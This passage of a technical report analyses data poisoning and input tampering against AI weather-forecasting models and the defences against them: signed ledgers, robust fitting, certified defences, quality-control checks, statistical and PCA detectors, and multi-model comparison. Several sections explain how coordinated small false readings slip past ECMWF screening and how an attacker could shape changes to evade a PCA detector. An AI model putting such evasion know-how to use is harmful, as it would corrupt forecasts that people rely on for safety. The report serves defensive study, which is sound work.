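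A digital signature solves that problem. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. An intruder who lacks the private key can't produce a valid signature for the altered file. NSA recommends signing the original data and having anyone who later changes it sign the new version.

The agencies also recommend a signed ledger that records where the data came from and every change since. People can add entries but can't edit old ones. Developers should verify the database before each training run and abort it if the check fails. For ERA5, such a ledger would also show whether a file held provisional or final data, which some copies don't indicate.

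A valid signature proves that the holder of the key signed the data and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the data is true. If the station at Charles de Gaulle Airport had signed its readings, the suspicious 21.9 °C would have had a valid signature too.

| Event | Is the signature still valid? | What could reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits a downloaded copy of an archive | No | The signature check |
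| An insider with the key alters the original | Yes | The ledger, or an older copy |
| Someone heats a thermometer | Yes | Neighbouring stations |
| A centre assimilates wrong snow depths by accident | Yes | Independent snow measurements |

Limiting who can write to the archive reduces the risk from insiders, and read-only snapshots let investigators compare the archive with earlier copies. Mahendran and colleagues also recommend access management for AI weather models. They note that the EU's AI Act requires measures against data poisoning in high-risk systems but doesn't specifically regulate weather forecasting, so they propose voluntary codes of conduct.

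Wikipedia publishes copies of its articles at known times, so an attacker can insert false edits just before a copy is made, leaving editors no time to remove them. The agencies cite an estimate that this could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia. They suggest holding edits for review before releasing a copy. The delay of two or three months before ERA5 becomes final also gives time to find errors.

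The agencies' advice on telling an attack from natural drift suits weather data less well. They say a gradual change in a model's inputs or accuracy is more likely to be drift, and an abrupt one more likely to be an attack. But ECMWF's own upgrades have changed the input to AIFS abruptly, and an attacker could shift a station's readings gradually, by a hundredth of a degree a week.

### Discarding the pairs that fit worst

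If false data gets into the archive anyway, developers can use robust fitting, which limits the influence of examples that don't fit the rest. In 2018, Jagielski and colleagues proposed a method called TRIM along with their attacks on regression. Suppose an archive holds N examples, and the developers believe that p of them are false. TRIM then works as follows:

1. Pick N − p examples at random and fit the model to them.
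2. Use that model to predict all N examples, and keep the N − p with the smallest errors.
3. Fit the model again to the examples kept.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error stops changing.

The one-parameter temperature forecaster shows why TRIM can work. With 100 true pairs and four false pairs of (5, −5), fitting the model to all 104 gives φ = −0.1. The fitted model still misses each false pair by 4.5, compared with about 1.1 for a typical true pair, so TRIM discards the four false pairs and φ returns to 0.8.

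The 25 pairs of (1, −1) are harder to remove. Fitting the model to all the pairs gives φ = 0.44, with an error of 1.44 on each false pair. If the true pairs follow a normal distribution, about four of them have larger errors, so TRIM's first pass discards about four true pairs and leaves about four false ones. The refitted model is better, which makes the false pairs stand out more in the next pass, and a few passes remove nearly all of them.

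That only works if the developers know that there are 25 false pairs. If they expect only five, TRIM discards the five pairs with the largest errors, and after a few passes all five are true ones. Most of these contradicted the poisoned model, so discarding them makes the model worse.

| False pairs in the archive | Pairs discarded | φ without TRIM | φ with TRIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × (5, −5) | 5 | −0.10 | about 0.8 |
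| 25 × (1, −1) | 25 | 0.44 | about 0.8 |
| 25 × (1, −1) | 5 | 0.44 | about 0.34 |

In the last row, the expected squared error rises from 0.49 without the defence to about 0.57 with it.

Jagielski and colleagues gave TRIM the correct number of false records, and its errors then stayed within 1% of those of unpoisoned models for the two main kinds of regression they tested, on all three of their datasets. It took about 0.02 seconds on the house prices. Older methods did far worse. Huber regression, for example, reduces the weight of large errors instead of discarding records, and its error on the house prices was more than three times that of an undefended model.

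For regression without a penalty on large parameters, there is also a proven limit on the damage. If p is at most 20% of the number of true records, the best possible solution to TRIM's problem has a mean squared error no more than 1.25 times that of the clean model. This guarantee covers at least 80% of the true records and applies only to the best solution, which TRIM may not find.

### Guessing how much is false

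In practice, developers don't know how many of their records are false. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, poisoned three datasets at a rate of 4% and ran the TRIM defense with guesses of that rate from 0% to 10%. Guesses that were too low left poison in the data, while those that were too high removed genuine records, which also raised the error.

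Their solution, iTrim, runs TRIM with increasing guesses at the amount of poison and measures the error on the records that remain. The error falls steeply while larger guesses remove more poison, but only slightly once the poison is gone, so iTrim stops when the error levels off. They tested it on warfarin doses with 2% poison, roughly the share of the dataset that an average contributor had supplied. The typical model's average error rose from 8.49 to 11.07 with the poison and fell back to 8.51 with iTrim.

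Huber regression withstood the attack in that test without an added defense, and its error rose only from 8.40 to 8.46. But it had failed badly against the attacks of Jagielski and colleagues, so a good result against one attack is little evidence that a method will withstand another.

*With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposed a defence called Proda, which draws many small random groups of records in the hope that at least one contains no poisoned records. If 20% of the records are poisoned, a group of 10 has a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, chance of being clean, so 50 groups will almost certainly include a clean one. A group of 100 would be clean about once in five billion draws. The method therefore suits models with few parameters, which can be estimated from a small group, but not neural networks.

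### Poison that fits the model

TRIM relies on false records having large errors. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, designed attacks that avoid this. In simplified form, the attacker chooses the false records to maximise:

α × damage − (1 − α) × risk of detection

With α = 1, the attacker cares only about damage and produces extreme records. A lower α produces records closer to the true ones, but each does less harm, so the attacker needs more of them. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that using more records is realistic for sensors, because many devices of the same make share a weakness and hacking more of them takes little extra effort.

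TRIM, Huber regression and a third defence, SEVER, were tested on four datasets, including one on household energy use. Against the stealthiest attacks, most of the defences gave larger errors than using no defence. In a separate artificial example, TRIM began to miss false records when they made up about 24% of the data, even though it was given the exact number of false records.

This is probably because enough poisoned data shifts the model's fit towards the false pairs. With 100 false pairs of (1, −1) added to the 100 true ones, φ is −0.1 and the model's error on each false pair is only 0.9. Its error is larger than that on about 40 of the true pairs, so TRIM would discard those first.

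BayesClean, a defence by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, fits a model that estimates its own uncertainty and rejects records too far from the model's prediction. When much of the data is poisoned, disagreement between true and false records widens the accepted range, so the defence is less likely to reject true records. It doesn't need to know how many records are false. BayesClean did better than most of the alternatives when more than 20% to 30% of the data was false, but defending neural networks remained difficult.

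Backdoors are even harder for these methods to find. In the forecaster with the extra input z, the finished model predicts with zero error the false example that planted the backdoor, so TRIM would keep that example. The NSA suggests adding clean data to outnumber poisoned examples, but this failed against backdoors in experiments by Souly and colleagues.

Defences made for forecasting models have begun to appear. *TimeGuard* (2026) describes one that works during training, and reports how it affects accuracy on unpoisoned data. On a traffic dataset, the average error of three networks rose by 1.8%. One network improved slightly, while another got 6.5% worse. (The paper gives 3.5% as the largest loss, which doesn't match its own table.) A developer with no sign of an attack has to decide whether the protection justifies the possible loss of accuracy.

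### When the outlier is a real storm

Deleting data that fits the model badly is especially risky in weather forecasting, because the most important events are rare and extreme. Suppose a record heat wave intensifies from an anomaly of 4 one day to 5 the next. The clean forecaster predicts 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 and misses by 1.8. For the false pair (1, −1), it predicts 0.8 and also misses by 1.8, so a filter based on error size would either keep both pairs or remove both.

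Filtering can also make a model overconfident. Suppose developers discard the worst-fitting 20 of the 100 pairs as a precaution, even though the archive is clean. φ hardly changes, but the typical error falls from 0.6 on all the pairs to about 0.4 on the remaining 80. The forecaster is no better at predicting real weather, though. An ensemble model trained on such data would probably learn too narrow a spread and underestimate the probability of extreme weather.

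The studies of TRIM and its successors mainly report average errors, which would barely change if filtering removed the only examples of a certain kind of storm from the training data. Developers who filter a weather archive should therefore test the model separately on extreme events whose records they have checked by other means.

They could also treat a large error as a reason to investigate a record rather than delete it. BayesClean has a middle category for suspicious records that deserve inspection, although Carnerero-Cano and colleagues rejected those records in their tests. Inspection is practical for an archive because nobody needs the answer within hours. A real storm leaves traces in pressure, wind, rain and satellite images, usually at more than one station. The case for removing a record is stronger if its only support is one instrument and neighbouring instruments contradict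 it.

### Defences with a guarantee

A certified defence comes with a proof that a given number of poisoned examples can't change the result by more than a stated amount, whatever values the attacker chooses within the permitted range. Without such a proof, a new attack can defeat a defence even if it passed every earlier test.

One approach is to divide the archive into separate parts, train a model on each, and use the median. Suppose the developers split the 100 pairs into five groups of 20 and obtain these values of φ:

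0.62, 0.73, 0.80, 0.88, 1.00

The median is 0.80. One false pair can corrupt only the group it is in, so the median stays between 0.73 and 0.88. Two false pairs can corrupt two groups, and the median stays between 0.62 and 1.00. Three can corrupt most of the groups, so the median is no longer guaranteed to stay within any range.

The drawback is that each model learns from less data. The estimates above vary widely because each group has only 20 pairs. A forecasting centre that divided the 44 years of data behind the AIFS ensemble into 11 blocks would have to train 11 models on four years each. The guarantee would hold with up to five corrupted blocks, but not if someone falsified a station's readings throughout the period, because that would affect all 11. The median could also combine one model's temperature with another's wind, and the two might be inconsistent.

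*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs only one model. At each training step, it calculates the lowest and highest values each parameter could reach if an attacker had altered some of the data.

A rough version for the one-parameter forecaster shows the principle. In each training step, every pair pulls φ up or down, and φ moves by a tenth of the average pull. The developers cap each pull at 1 in either direction, which is called clipping. Replacing one of the 100 pairs with a false one can change its pull by at most 2, from 1 to −1. That changes the average by 0.02 and φ by 0.002. After 50 steps, the false pair can have shifted φ by at most:

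50 × 0.002 = 0.1

The same calculation for 25 false pairs gives a limit of 2.5, which is too loose to be useful. Clipping also reduces the influence of true extremes. The heat wave that went from 4 to 5 would pull on the clean model with a strength of 4 × 1.8 = 7.2, but clipping reduces this to 1.

Sosnin and colleagues applied their method to regression as well as classification. For a small network that predicts household electricity use, they obtained a useful limit on the error even if an attacker slightly altered every training example. They also fine-tuned the last layers of a network that predicts a car's steering angle, and calculated how far false labels could raise its error. Training with the method usually took less than twice as long.

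However, its guarantees get weaker as networks get larger, because it assumes the worst case for every parameter at once. Useful guarantees often required larger batches or fewer passes through the data. The guarantees would probably become too weak to be useful over a training run as long as the AIFS ensemble's.

Sosnin and colleagues also used images of handwritten digits, some with false labels, to compare their method with dividing the data. Dividing the data took 3,000 models and about 20 hours, while their method took seconds. But dividing the data gave the stronger guarantee in every case.

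Both methods assume that the attacker's choices are fixed in advance. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) provides limits for an attacker who watches the model learn and adjusts the poisoned data in response. These limits would matter more for a continuously retrained forecasting model.

### Repairing a poisoned model

Once developers discover poisoning, they need to know which examples caused the damage. The ledger and old snapshots may show what changed and when. If they don't, the developers can try to trace the model's errors back to the examples that caused them.

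An influence function estimates how the model would change without a particular example, so that nobody has to retrain the model once for each one. With a single false pair (5, −5) in the archive, φ is 0.44 and the model misses that pair by −7.2. The estimated effect of removing it is:

−5 × (−7.2) / 125 = 0.29

The true effect is 0.36, because φ returns to 0.8. The estimate correctly identifies a very influential pair, but it is a fifth too low even for this simple model. Sosnin and colleagues warn that such estimates can be inaccurate for neural networks. With 25 false pairs of (1, −1), each shifts φ by only about 0.01. Some true pairs have as much influence, so no false pair stands out.

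*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) addresses the related question of how few training labels someone would have to change to reverse a particular prediction. For one image of a handwritten digit, the minimum was two. Investigators could start by checking those two labels, but the result doesn't show that anyone falsified them. The method works only for linear classifiers.

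The most reliable repair is to retrain from a clean copy of the data. This may take less work if the developers saved the model at intermediate stages. If the poison were only in the recent analyses used to fine-tune the AIFS ensemble, ECMWF could return to the model saved before fine-tuning and repeat only that short final stage. A method called SISA also limits retraining. It trains separate models on separate parts of the data, so developers need to retrain only the affected ones. Like other ways of dividing the data, SISA may make the model less accurate.

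Restoring a clean weather archive can be harder than retraining the model. Deleting a false observation doesn't remove its effects on later analyses. The forecasting centre has to rerun the assimilation from the date the tampering began, which it can do only if it has kept the original observations and knows which ones are false.

Researchers are also trying to develop machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of bad data without full retraining. The one-parameter forecaster shows why further training on clean data isn't enough. If poison has changed φ, clean pairs will pull it back towards 0.8, but they have no effect on δ, so the backdoor will remain. In a real network, the trigger shares parameters with everything else the model has learned, so clean training may weaken the backdoor gradually, as Souly and colleagues found with language models.

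Hershkovitz describes methods for tracing and unlearning poisoned data as immature and costly. After approximate unlearning, developers at a forecasting centre can't test whether the backdoor is gone if they don't know its trigger.

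## Can tampered observations be detected before they enter a forecast?

Forecasting centres check every observation before they use it, but they designed the checks to catch faulty instruments, not fraud. The checks reject a thermometer reading of 70 °C but often accept a false reading of a believable size. Tests built specifically to find calculated attacks have had mixed results.

### The checks at ECMWF

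When a report arrives, ECMWF's software first looks for obvious problems, such as an impossible position or a missing value. For satellite data, it also checks that the values lie within climatological limits. JCSDA's *Generic QC Filters*, part of the manual for an American assimilation system called JEDI, gives an example of a range check that rejects certain satellite readings below 240 K or above 300 K. The range has to be wide enough for all real weather, so it can't catch a reading that is only 4 °C wrong.

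The software then checks a blocklist, part of which covers stations whose recent reports were too noisy or biased compared with ECMWF's own short forecasts. ECMWF usually updates this list once a month, so a station that starts to report false values may stay in use for weeks.

The next check compares each reading with the background, the short forecast that serves as the first guess:

ratio = (reading − background)² / (background error variance + observation error variance)

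For untampered data, this ratio averages 1. For temperature, wind and humidity, ECMWF labels a reading "probably incorrect" if the ratio exceeds 16 and "incorrect" if it exceeds 25. It generally rejects only the "incorrect" readings, which are more than five standard deviations from the background.

*Huber norm quality control in the IFS* (Tavolato and Isaksen, 2010) reports that when ECMWF introduced a new way of handling outliers, it typically relaxed the limit on how far an observation may differ from the background, a short-range forecast, from about five standard deviations to 15. In extreme weather, the background may put a storm in the wrong place or make it too weak, and a strict limit would then reject the readings that could correct the error. The current documentation lists the stricter limits but revises them for selected observations, so either limit could apply to a given instrument.

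ECMWF does not apply this check to winds that satellites infer from the roughness of the sea. It excludes these winds near ice and land, and otherwise mainly requires that neither the measured wind nor the model's wind exceeds 35 m/s.

Readings that pass all these checks can still lose influence during assimilation. In the simple formula from the first section, K stays the same however far a reading is from the background. This follows from assuming normally distributed errors, as Holm (2014) explains in *Variational Quality Control*, an ECMWF training lecture. Since 2009, ECMWF has instead used the Huber norm for conventional observations, such as observations from weather stations and balloons. Under this rule, the penalty for disagreeing with a reading grows with the square of the disagreement up to a set point, and only in proportion to the disagreement after that.

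Suppose the background error variance is 1, the observation error variance is 4, and the Huber norm starts to limit a reading's influence when it differs from the analysis by more than 4 °C. A reading 20 °C above the background would shift the analysis by 4 °C under the old rule but only 1 °C under the Huber norm. A reading 4 °C above the background would shift it by 0.8 °C under both.

ECMWF's list of screening steps contains no separate test for a sudden jump at a station or for disagreement with its neighbours. Neighbouring readings affect a reading's weight during assimilation, which corrects the background in four rounds. From the second round on, ECMWF recalculates the weights using an estimate that all the observations have already influenced. If a station's neighbours contradict its reading, the estimate stays far from that reading, and the reading gets less weight. Since May 2026,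 ECMWF has also repeated the screening between rounds. However, if many false readings agree, they can pull the estimate towards themselves in the first round and make accurate readings look wrong in the next.

ECMWF also thins out surface reports that lie in the same box, about 17 km wide. This stops someone from gaining influence by crowding false stations into one town. But the software could discard a genuine report and keep a false one, because it chooses which to keep based on the report's type, how well the station's height matches the model's terrain, and whether the report includes a usable pressure reading.

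### One large jump or many small shifts

Suppose that the true temperature and the background agree, and one station jumps to 4 °C above both within minutes. With the same variances as before, the ratio is:

4² / (1 + 4) = 3.2

This ratio is far below the limit of 25. The reading would have to be 11.2 °C too high to reach that limit, or 33.5 °C too high if the limit were 15 standard deviations. Even for an excellent station with an observation error variance of 1, the ratio would be only 8.

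According to JCSDA, JEDI includes a different version of this check, which calculates the probability that a reading is grossly wrong. Suppose one reading in 100 is grossly wrong, and such errors are spread evenly over a range of 40 °C. For a reading 4 °C above the background, the probability falls from 1% to 0.7%, because readings without gross errors are often that far from the background. At 10 °C above the background, it rises to 97%. JEDI can pass the result to a "buddy check", which compares neighbouring stations.

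A single comparison with a neighbouring station may not reveal tampering either. If both stations have a background error variance of 4, the difference between their readings has a variance of 4 + 4 = 8, so a difference of 4 °C is only 1.4 standard deviations. But much of that variance comes from lasting local differences, such as one station standing in a valley, which hardly affect how the temperature changes over ten minutes. If ten-minute changes at the two stations normally agree to within about 0.5 °C, a jump of 4 °C at only one of them is eight times the usual difference. People spotted the suspicious readings in Paris this way. An automatic check would sometimes flag real weather too, because a thunderstorm can cool one station before it reaches the next.

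Now suppose that 100 stations across a region each read 0.5 °C too high. The table compares the two cases.

| Check | One station jumps by 4 °C | 100 stations read 0.5 °C too high |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible range | Passes | Pass |
| Change over time | Fails, if the centre checks for jumps | Pass, if the shift grows slowly |
| Agreement with neighbours | Fails, if the check compares changes | Pass, because the false readings agree |
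| Distance from the background | Passes (ratio 3.2) | Pass (ratio 0.05 each) |
| Monthly blocklist | Passes, because one reading hardly affects a month's statistics | Probably pass, unless the shift is large for a station bias |
| Down-weighting | Keeps its full weight | Keep their full weight |
| Error in the analysis | 0.8 °C | about 0.5 °C |

Nearly all of the 100 stations' 0.5 °C error enters the analysis because together they count as one very accurate instrument, with an error variance of 4/100 = 0.04. Averaging their readings before the background check wouldn't expose the tampering. Even without tampering, the average would differ from the background by about 1 °C because of the background's own error, so a shift of 0.5 °C looks normal.

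Comparing the stations with 100 others in the same region that belong to a different owner would work better, because the shared background error cancels. The difference between the two averages then has a standard deviation of:

√(0.04 + 0.04) = 0.28 °C

A shift of 0.5 °C is 1.8 standard errors in one set of readings and 5.6 in the average of ten independent sets. The centre would need older records to rule out a lasting difference between the networks' instruments or sites, and would have to do so before the repeated false readings pulled the background towards them.

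A constant shift in a satellite's data would probably do less harm than a pattern of small increases and decreases that average zero, like the one in the GenCast attack. ECMWF's assimilation estimates and corrects the biases of many satellite instruments, so it should remove much of a constant shift, but it wouldn't necessarily remove that kind of pattern.

### Testing for extra noise

Imgrund and colleagues argue that ordinary quality control can't detect such a pattern, because centres designed it for natural errors. They therefore tried an idealised detector on their attack and on two earlier methods. It rests on the assumption that the errors in an untampered analysis are random, with a constant variance that the defender knows exactly. If the background error variance is σ² and the attacker's changes have variance ε², then:

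total variance with an attack = σ² + ε²

The detector uses a chi-square test for variance. It sums the squared errors, divides by the known variance, and checks whether the result is larger than chance would explain. For each attack, Imgrund and colleagues estimated the least noise that would produce a false extreme, even if it exceeded their usual limit, and calculated how likely the test was to detect it.

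| Method | Wind | Temperature | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | over 99.99% | 99.92% | over 99.99% |
| DP-Attacker | 95.04% | 45.85% | 95.33% |
| Imgrund and colleagues' attack | 3.07% | 2.96% | 0.20% |

The paper's own attack goes undetected because it needs less noise. The test uses only the total variance, so the arrangement of the changes on the map doesn't affect the result.

### How much noise can hide?

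Even without an attack, a measured variance differs slightly from the true one. The square of a normally distributed error with variance 1 has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so the average of N independent squares has a typical relative error of √(2/N). For the roughly five million values in one of GenCast's input states, this is:

√(2 / 5,000,000) = 0.00063, or 0.063%

An attack that raises the total variance by much less than the sampling error will go unnoticed. The paper defines its limit on the "increase in noise" as a percentage of the background error's standard deviation, so the 0.08% needed for a false wind or temperature extreme means that ε is 0.0008σ. This raises the total variance by only 0.0008², or 0.000064%, which is a thousandth of the sampling error and too small for any test of total variance to detect.

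But then the test couldn't have detected the earlier methods so often. On average, DP-Attacker produced extreme temperatures with less than 0.25% more noise, yet the test caught nearly half of its temperature attacks. The calculation behind the table must have used another definition. There are two obvious candidates:

| Meaning of "0.08% more noise" | Typical change, compared with the background error | Rise in total variance | Rise divided by sampling error |
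|---|---|---|---|
| The changes are 0.08% as large as the background error | 0.08% | 0.000064% | 0.001 |
| The total variance rises by 0.08% | 2.8% | 0.08% | 1.3 |
| The total standard deviation rises by 0.08% | 4.0% | 0.16% | 2.5 |

The second row fits the published detection rates best. If the test raises an alarm when the variance is 3.1 sampling errors too high, it should catch about 3% of attacks that add 0.08% to the variance and about half of those that add 0.2%. At the attack's 0.25% limit, the changes would be 5% as large as the background error, compared with the 7% estimated earlier.

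The paper gives no false-alarm rate, so its detection rate of 3% is hard to interpret. A threshold of 3.1 sampling errors would produce about one false alarm in 1,000 analyses, or fewer than one a year at two analyses a day. If a centre accepted false alarms in 5% of analyses, about 36 a year, the same test would detect roughly 35% of the wind and temperature attacks.

If an attacker has to sustain the attack, the defender gets more data. Ten analyses contain 50 million values, which reduces the sampling error to 0.02%. A rise of 0.08% is then four times the sampling error, and the test would catch about 80% of such attacks at the stricter threshold.

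These figures depend on ideal conditions. Errors at neighbouring points are similar, so five million values might contain only as much information as 50,000 independent ones. The sampling error would then be 0.63%, about eight times the rise in variance. The defender would also have to know the normal variance, which changes with the weather, to within a few hundredths of a percent. So Imgrund and colleagues are right that a test of total variance wouldn't work in practice.

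### Looking for the attacker's pattern

The paper also concludes that statistical detection in general is "not a viable approach". Its experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion, because calculated changes have a pattern that the test doesn't check for.

Suppose the defender knew the pattern. They could multiply the error at each point by the pattern's value there and add up the results. The random errors would mostly cancel, while the attacker's changes would all add together. If the changes are 2.8% as large as the natural errors, the total would exceed its usual random variation by a factor of:

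0.028 × √5,000,000 ≈ 63

So changes that barely affect the total variance could be obvious to someone who knew which pattern to look for. Even a guess that had a correlation of only 0.1 with the true pattern would give a factor of about 6.

A forecasting centre can compute the same gradients as the attacker, so it could work out in advance which changes would produce a false storm over each major city and search each new analysis for them. However, it can't see the errors in the analysis directly, only how the analysis differs from the background or another estimate. Natural errors also tend to grow fastest in the patterns that matter most to the forecast, so an untampered analysis may contain similar patterns. The centre's real advantage would be much smaller than 63, and Imgrund and colleagues didn't measure it.

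The paper later says, more cautiously, that other detection methods might do better. The attack doesn't have to obey strict physical relationships between variables, so a test for physical inconsistencies might expose it. But measurement errors also make honest data slightly inconsistent, and a detector of unusual weather would also flag real extremes.

An attacker can also make the tampering harder to detect. FABLE, the attack by Deng and colleagues, preserves the natural patterns that many such detectors would check.

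### A detector tested on false storm tracks

Deng, Luo and colleagues tested a detector based on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main ways in which values vary together. Two stations in the same valley, for example, usually warm and cool together, so one component, their average, describes most of the variation in their readings. If one station reads 4 °C above normal and the other reads normally, the average is 2 °C above normal, which leaves a difference of 2 °C at each station that the component doesn't explain. If both read 4 °C too high, neither differs from the average, and nothing looks wrong. A PCA detector can therefore miss a coordinated shift for the same reason that a neighbour check can.

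The detector was fitted to clean GraphCast inputs from 285 tropical cyclones, excluding any within a week of the test storms. For each weather variable, it kept enough components to explain 95% of the variation. An input's score was its average unexplained error across 11 groups of variables, relative to the normal level for clean data. The three alarm thresholds were the scores that 5%, 2% and 1% of clean inputs exceeded.

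The standard detector easily caught an adapted general-purpose attack, which had an average score of 165, compared with 0.8 for clean inputs. Cyc-Attack, the study's own method for moving storms in a forecast, scored only 1.1. A second detector gives more weight to the variables Cyc-Attack disturbs most. For each of ten storms, it learned these weights from attacks on the other nine, leaving that storm for testing.

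| Detector and attack | Caught at 5% false alarms | Caught at 2% | Caught at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard detector, general-purpose attack | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Standard detector, Cyc-Attack | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| Detector trained on Cyc-Attack, Cyc-Attack | 80% | 70% | 0% |

With ten storms, each one counts for ten percentage points. The trained detector raised no false alarms on the clean inputs for the same storms, but ten clean inputs are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A detector with a 25% false-alarm rate would still raise none on ten clean inputs about 6% of the time. The drop from 70% to zero at the strictest threshold is also hard to interpret, because 1% of 285 cyclones is about three, so a few unusual storms determine where that threshold lies.

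At two analyses a day, a 2% false-alarm rate would mean about 15 false alarms a year. A centre could investigate that many, but it would have to finish each investigation before the forecast was due. The rate might differ in ordinary weather, because the detector was trained only on the conditions in which cyclones form.

The results probably don't apply to the GenCast attack. It made much smaller changes than Cyc-Attack, so it would leave less unexplained error for PCA to detect.

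Deng, Luo and colleagues also didn't test an attacker who knows about the detector. Such an attacker could fit similar components to public ERA5 data and, after each step of the search, remove the part of the changes that those components can't explain. The detector would then find almost nothing unusual. This restriction might leave too little freedom to move a storm, but the components retain 95% of the normal variation, so the attacker would still have many patterns to choose from.

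## What protects the forecast if tampering is missed?

If false data gets past every check, a forecasting centre can still compare its forecast with other forecasts, use models that react less to small changes in their inputs, and have people review the result. Each of these stops only some attacks.

### Comparing the AI forecast with a physics-based one

Imgrund and colleagues consider a scheme in which a centre runs a physics-based model only when its AI model forecasts extreme weather. The centre would keep the speed of AI on ordinary days and still get a second forecast before issuing a warning. This would expose many false storms created by tampering, but if tampering hid a real storm from the AI model, the physics-based model would not run.

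ECMWF runs its physics-based model every day anyway, so it can compare the two forecasts whenever either one contains a storm.

| Attack | AI forecast | Physics-based forecast | Compare only if the AI model forecasts a storm | Compare if either model does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invents a storm in the AI model | Storm | No storm | Models disagree | Models disagree |
| Hides a storm from the AI model | No storm | Storm | No comparison | Models disagree |
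| Invents a storm in both | Storm | Storm | Models agree | Models agree |
| Hides a storm from both | No storm | No storm | No comparison | No comparison |

The last two rows are possible because AIFS and the IFS start from the same analysis, and because physics-based models also react strongly to some small changes.

Disagreement doesn't prove that anyone has tampered with the data. Suppose the two models disagree about a severe storm in 5% of a region's forecasts for ordinary reasons, and an attacker makes them disagree in one forecast in 10,000. The chance that a given disagreement comes from an attack is then:

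0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.05) = 0.002, or 0.2%

Disagreement between models also doesn't show which one is right. Imgrund and colleagues point out that AI models have predicted some extreme events earlier and more accurately than physics-based ones. But in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, Kocsis and Baran (2026) found that, before any statistical correction, the physics-based IFS ensemble was substantially more accurate than the AI-based AIFS ensemble at every range they tested. A centre therefore can't trust the same model every time. Knowing how much the models normally disagree would help, and comparison projects like the one in *WP-MIP* (2026) could help measure this.

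Imgrund and colleagues conclude that running both kinds of model is not an adequate defence. That seems too harsh when tampering hides a storm, because a forecaster can act without knowing which model is right. Suppose preparing for a storm costs €1 million, and being caught unprepared costs €20 million. Preparing makes sense if the chance of a storm is above 1/20, or 5%. A forecaster who finds the two models equally believable would put the chance at about 50% and issue a warning. The same rule would lead to a warning about an invented storm, so comparing the models does less to prevent false alarms.

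This protection lasts only as long as centres keep running physics-based models. According to Kocsis and Baran, AIFS produces forecasts ten times faster than the physics-based model and uses about a thousandth of the energy, so centres may be tempted to run the older model less often.

### Ensembles of one model and of several

An ensemble from a single model gives little protection. Suppose each of 51 members has an independent error of about 2 °C, and a false analysis adds the same 3 °C to all of them. The typical error of their average is:

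√(3² + 2²/51) = 3.01 °C

Averaging the ensemble members removes nearly all of their independent error but none of the error they share. The members still differ by about 2 °C, as they would without tampering, so their spread doesn't reveal the attack. The attack on GenCast worked against the median of five members, and adding more would probably not have stopped it.

Combining different models should help more. *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (2026) reports on blending the AIFS ensemble with MOGREPS-UK, the Met Office's physics-based ensemble for Britain. The blend improved forecasts of temperature and wind speed, especially where the two models tended to make different errors. That study dealt with ordinary errors, but differences between models should also help in an attack, because a change that exploits a fault in one model may not affect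 the other. Using models from two centres also helps if each centre makes its own analysis, although both will use many of the same satellites.

Protection also depends on how a centre combines the models. Suppose three models forecast 18, 20 and 45 °C, and the last is false. The average is 27.7 °C, but the median is 20 °C. The median fails if the attack misleads two of the three models. The blending study recommends giving more weight to more accurate models. This makes sense on ordinary days, but it gives an attacker who misleads the best model more influence over the blend. If that model has a weight of 0.8, a false increase of 25 °C in its forecast raises the blend by 20 °C.

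Mahendran and colleagues suggest that if a centre used enough models, an attacker might be unable to mislead most of them with a change small enough to hide. Suppose, for simplicity, that the models are equally sensitive but react to unrelated patterns in the input. To move two models as far as one, the attacker has to add two patterns together, which makes the total change √2 times as large. For m models, the factor is √m. Controlling the median of five models means misleading three, so the change has to be √3, or about 1.7, times as large as for one model.

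Real models share some of their sensitivities, so the factor would be smaller. For example, changes calculated for GenCast still removed about half of the target rain from GraphCast's forecasts. Using several models therefore makes an attack harder, but perhaps not by much.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a model to give the right answer even when someone has altered its input. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) describes a typical procedure:

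1. Train the forecaster on clean data.
2. Pick some examples and calculate the input changes that most increase the forecaster's error on them.
3. Train the forecaster further on the altered inputs, keeping the original correct answers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new examples.

Protecting a forecast against missed tampering can make ordinary forecasts worse, as the one-parameter temperature forecaster shows. It multiplies today's anomaly by φ = 0.8 to predict tomorrow's. Suppose an attacker can shift today's anomaly by 0.5 in either direction. The shift changes the forecast by 0.5 × φ, so a smaller φ limits the damage. If the anomalies follow a normal distribution, the φ that gives the lowest error under attack is about 0.5.

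| Training | φ | Squared error on clean data | Squared error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.78 |

The forecaster's skill on clean data falls from 0.64 to 0.55, and its forecasts worsen most on extreme days. After an anomaly of 3, it predicts 1.5 instead of 2.4, so it will usually underestimate how long a heat wave lasts.

Step 3 causes a special problem in weather forecasting. Mahendran and colleagues compare it with teaching a self-driving car to recognise people who wear confusing prints on their clothes. The original answer remains correct there because a person in a strange T-shirt is still a person, but a slightly different atmosphere may produce different weather. If a small change in wind would send a hurricane out to sea instead of towards a city, training the model to forecast the same landfall in both cases would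 teach it something false.

They therefore recommend using altered inputs only where the model reacts strongly and the real atmosphere would not. Developers could try to identify those cases by running the altered inputs through a physics-based model. They could also use that model's forecast as the correct answer for the altered input, but that would require a slow model run for each example.

Imgrund and colleagues expect adversarial training to require too much computing or to make forecasts worse. The amount of computing may be manageable if developers use it only for fine-tuning. Ueyama and colleagues took about 14 seconds to calculate an attack on GenCast. At that speed, attacking one example in each of the AIFS ensemble's 300,000 main training steps would take 49 days, but doing so in its 7,900 fine-tuning steps would take 31 hours. Real training uses several examples per step, which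 would increase these times, though centres can spread the work over many processors.

### What robustness costs in accuracy

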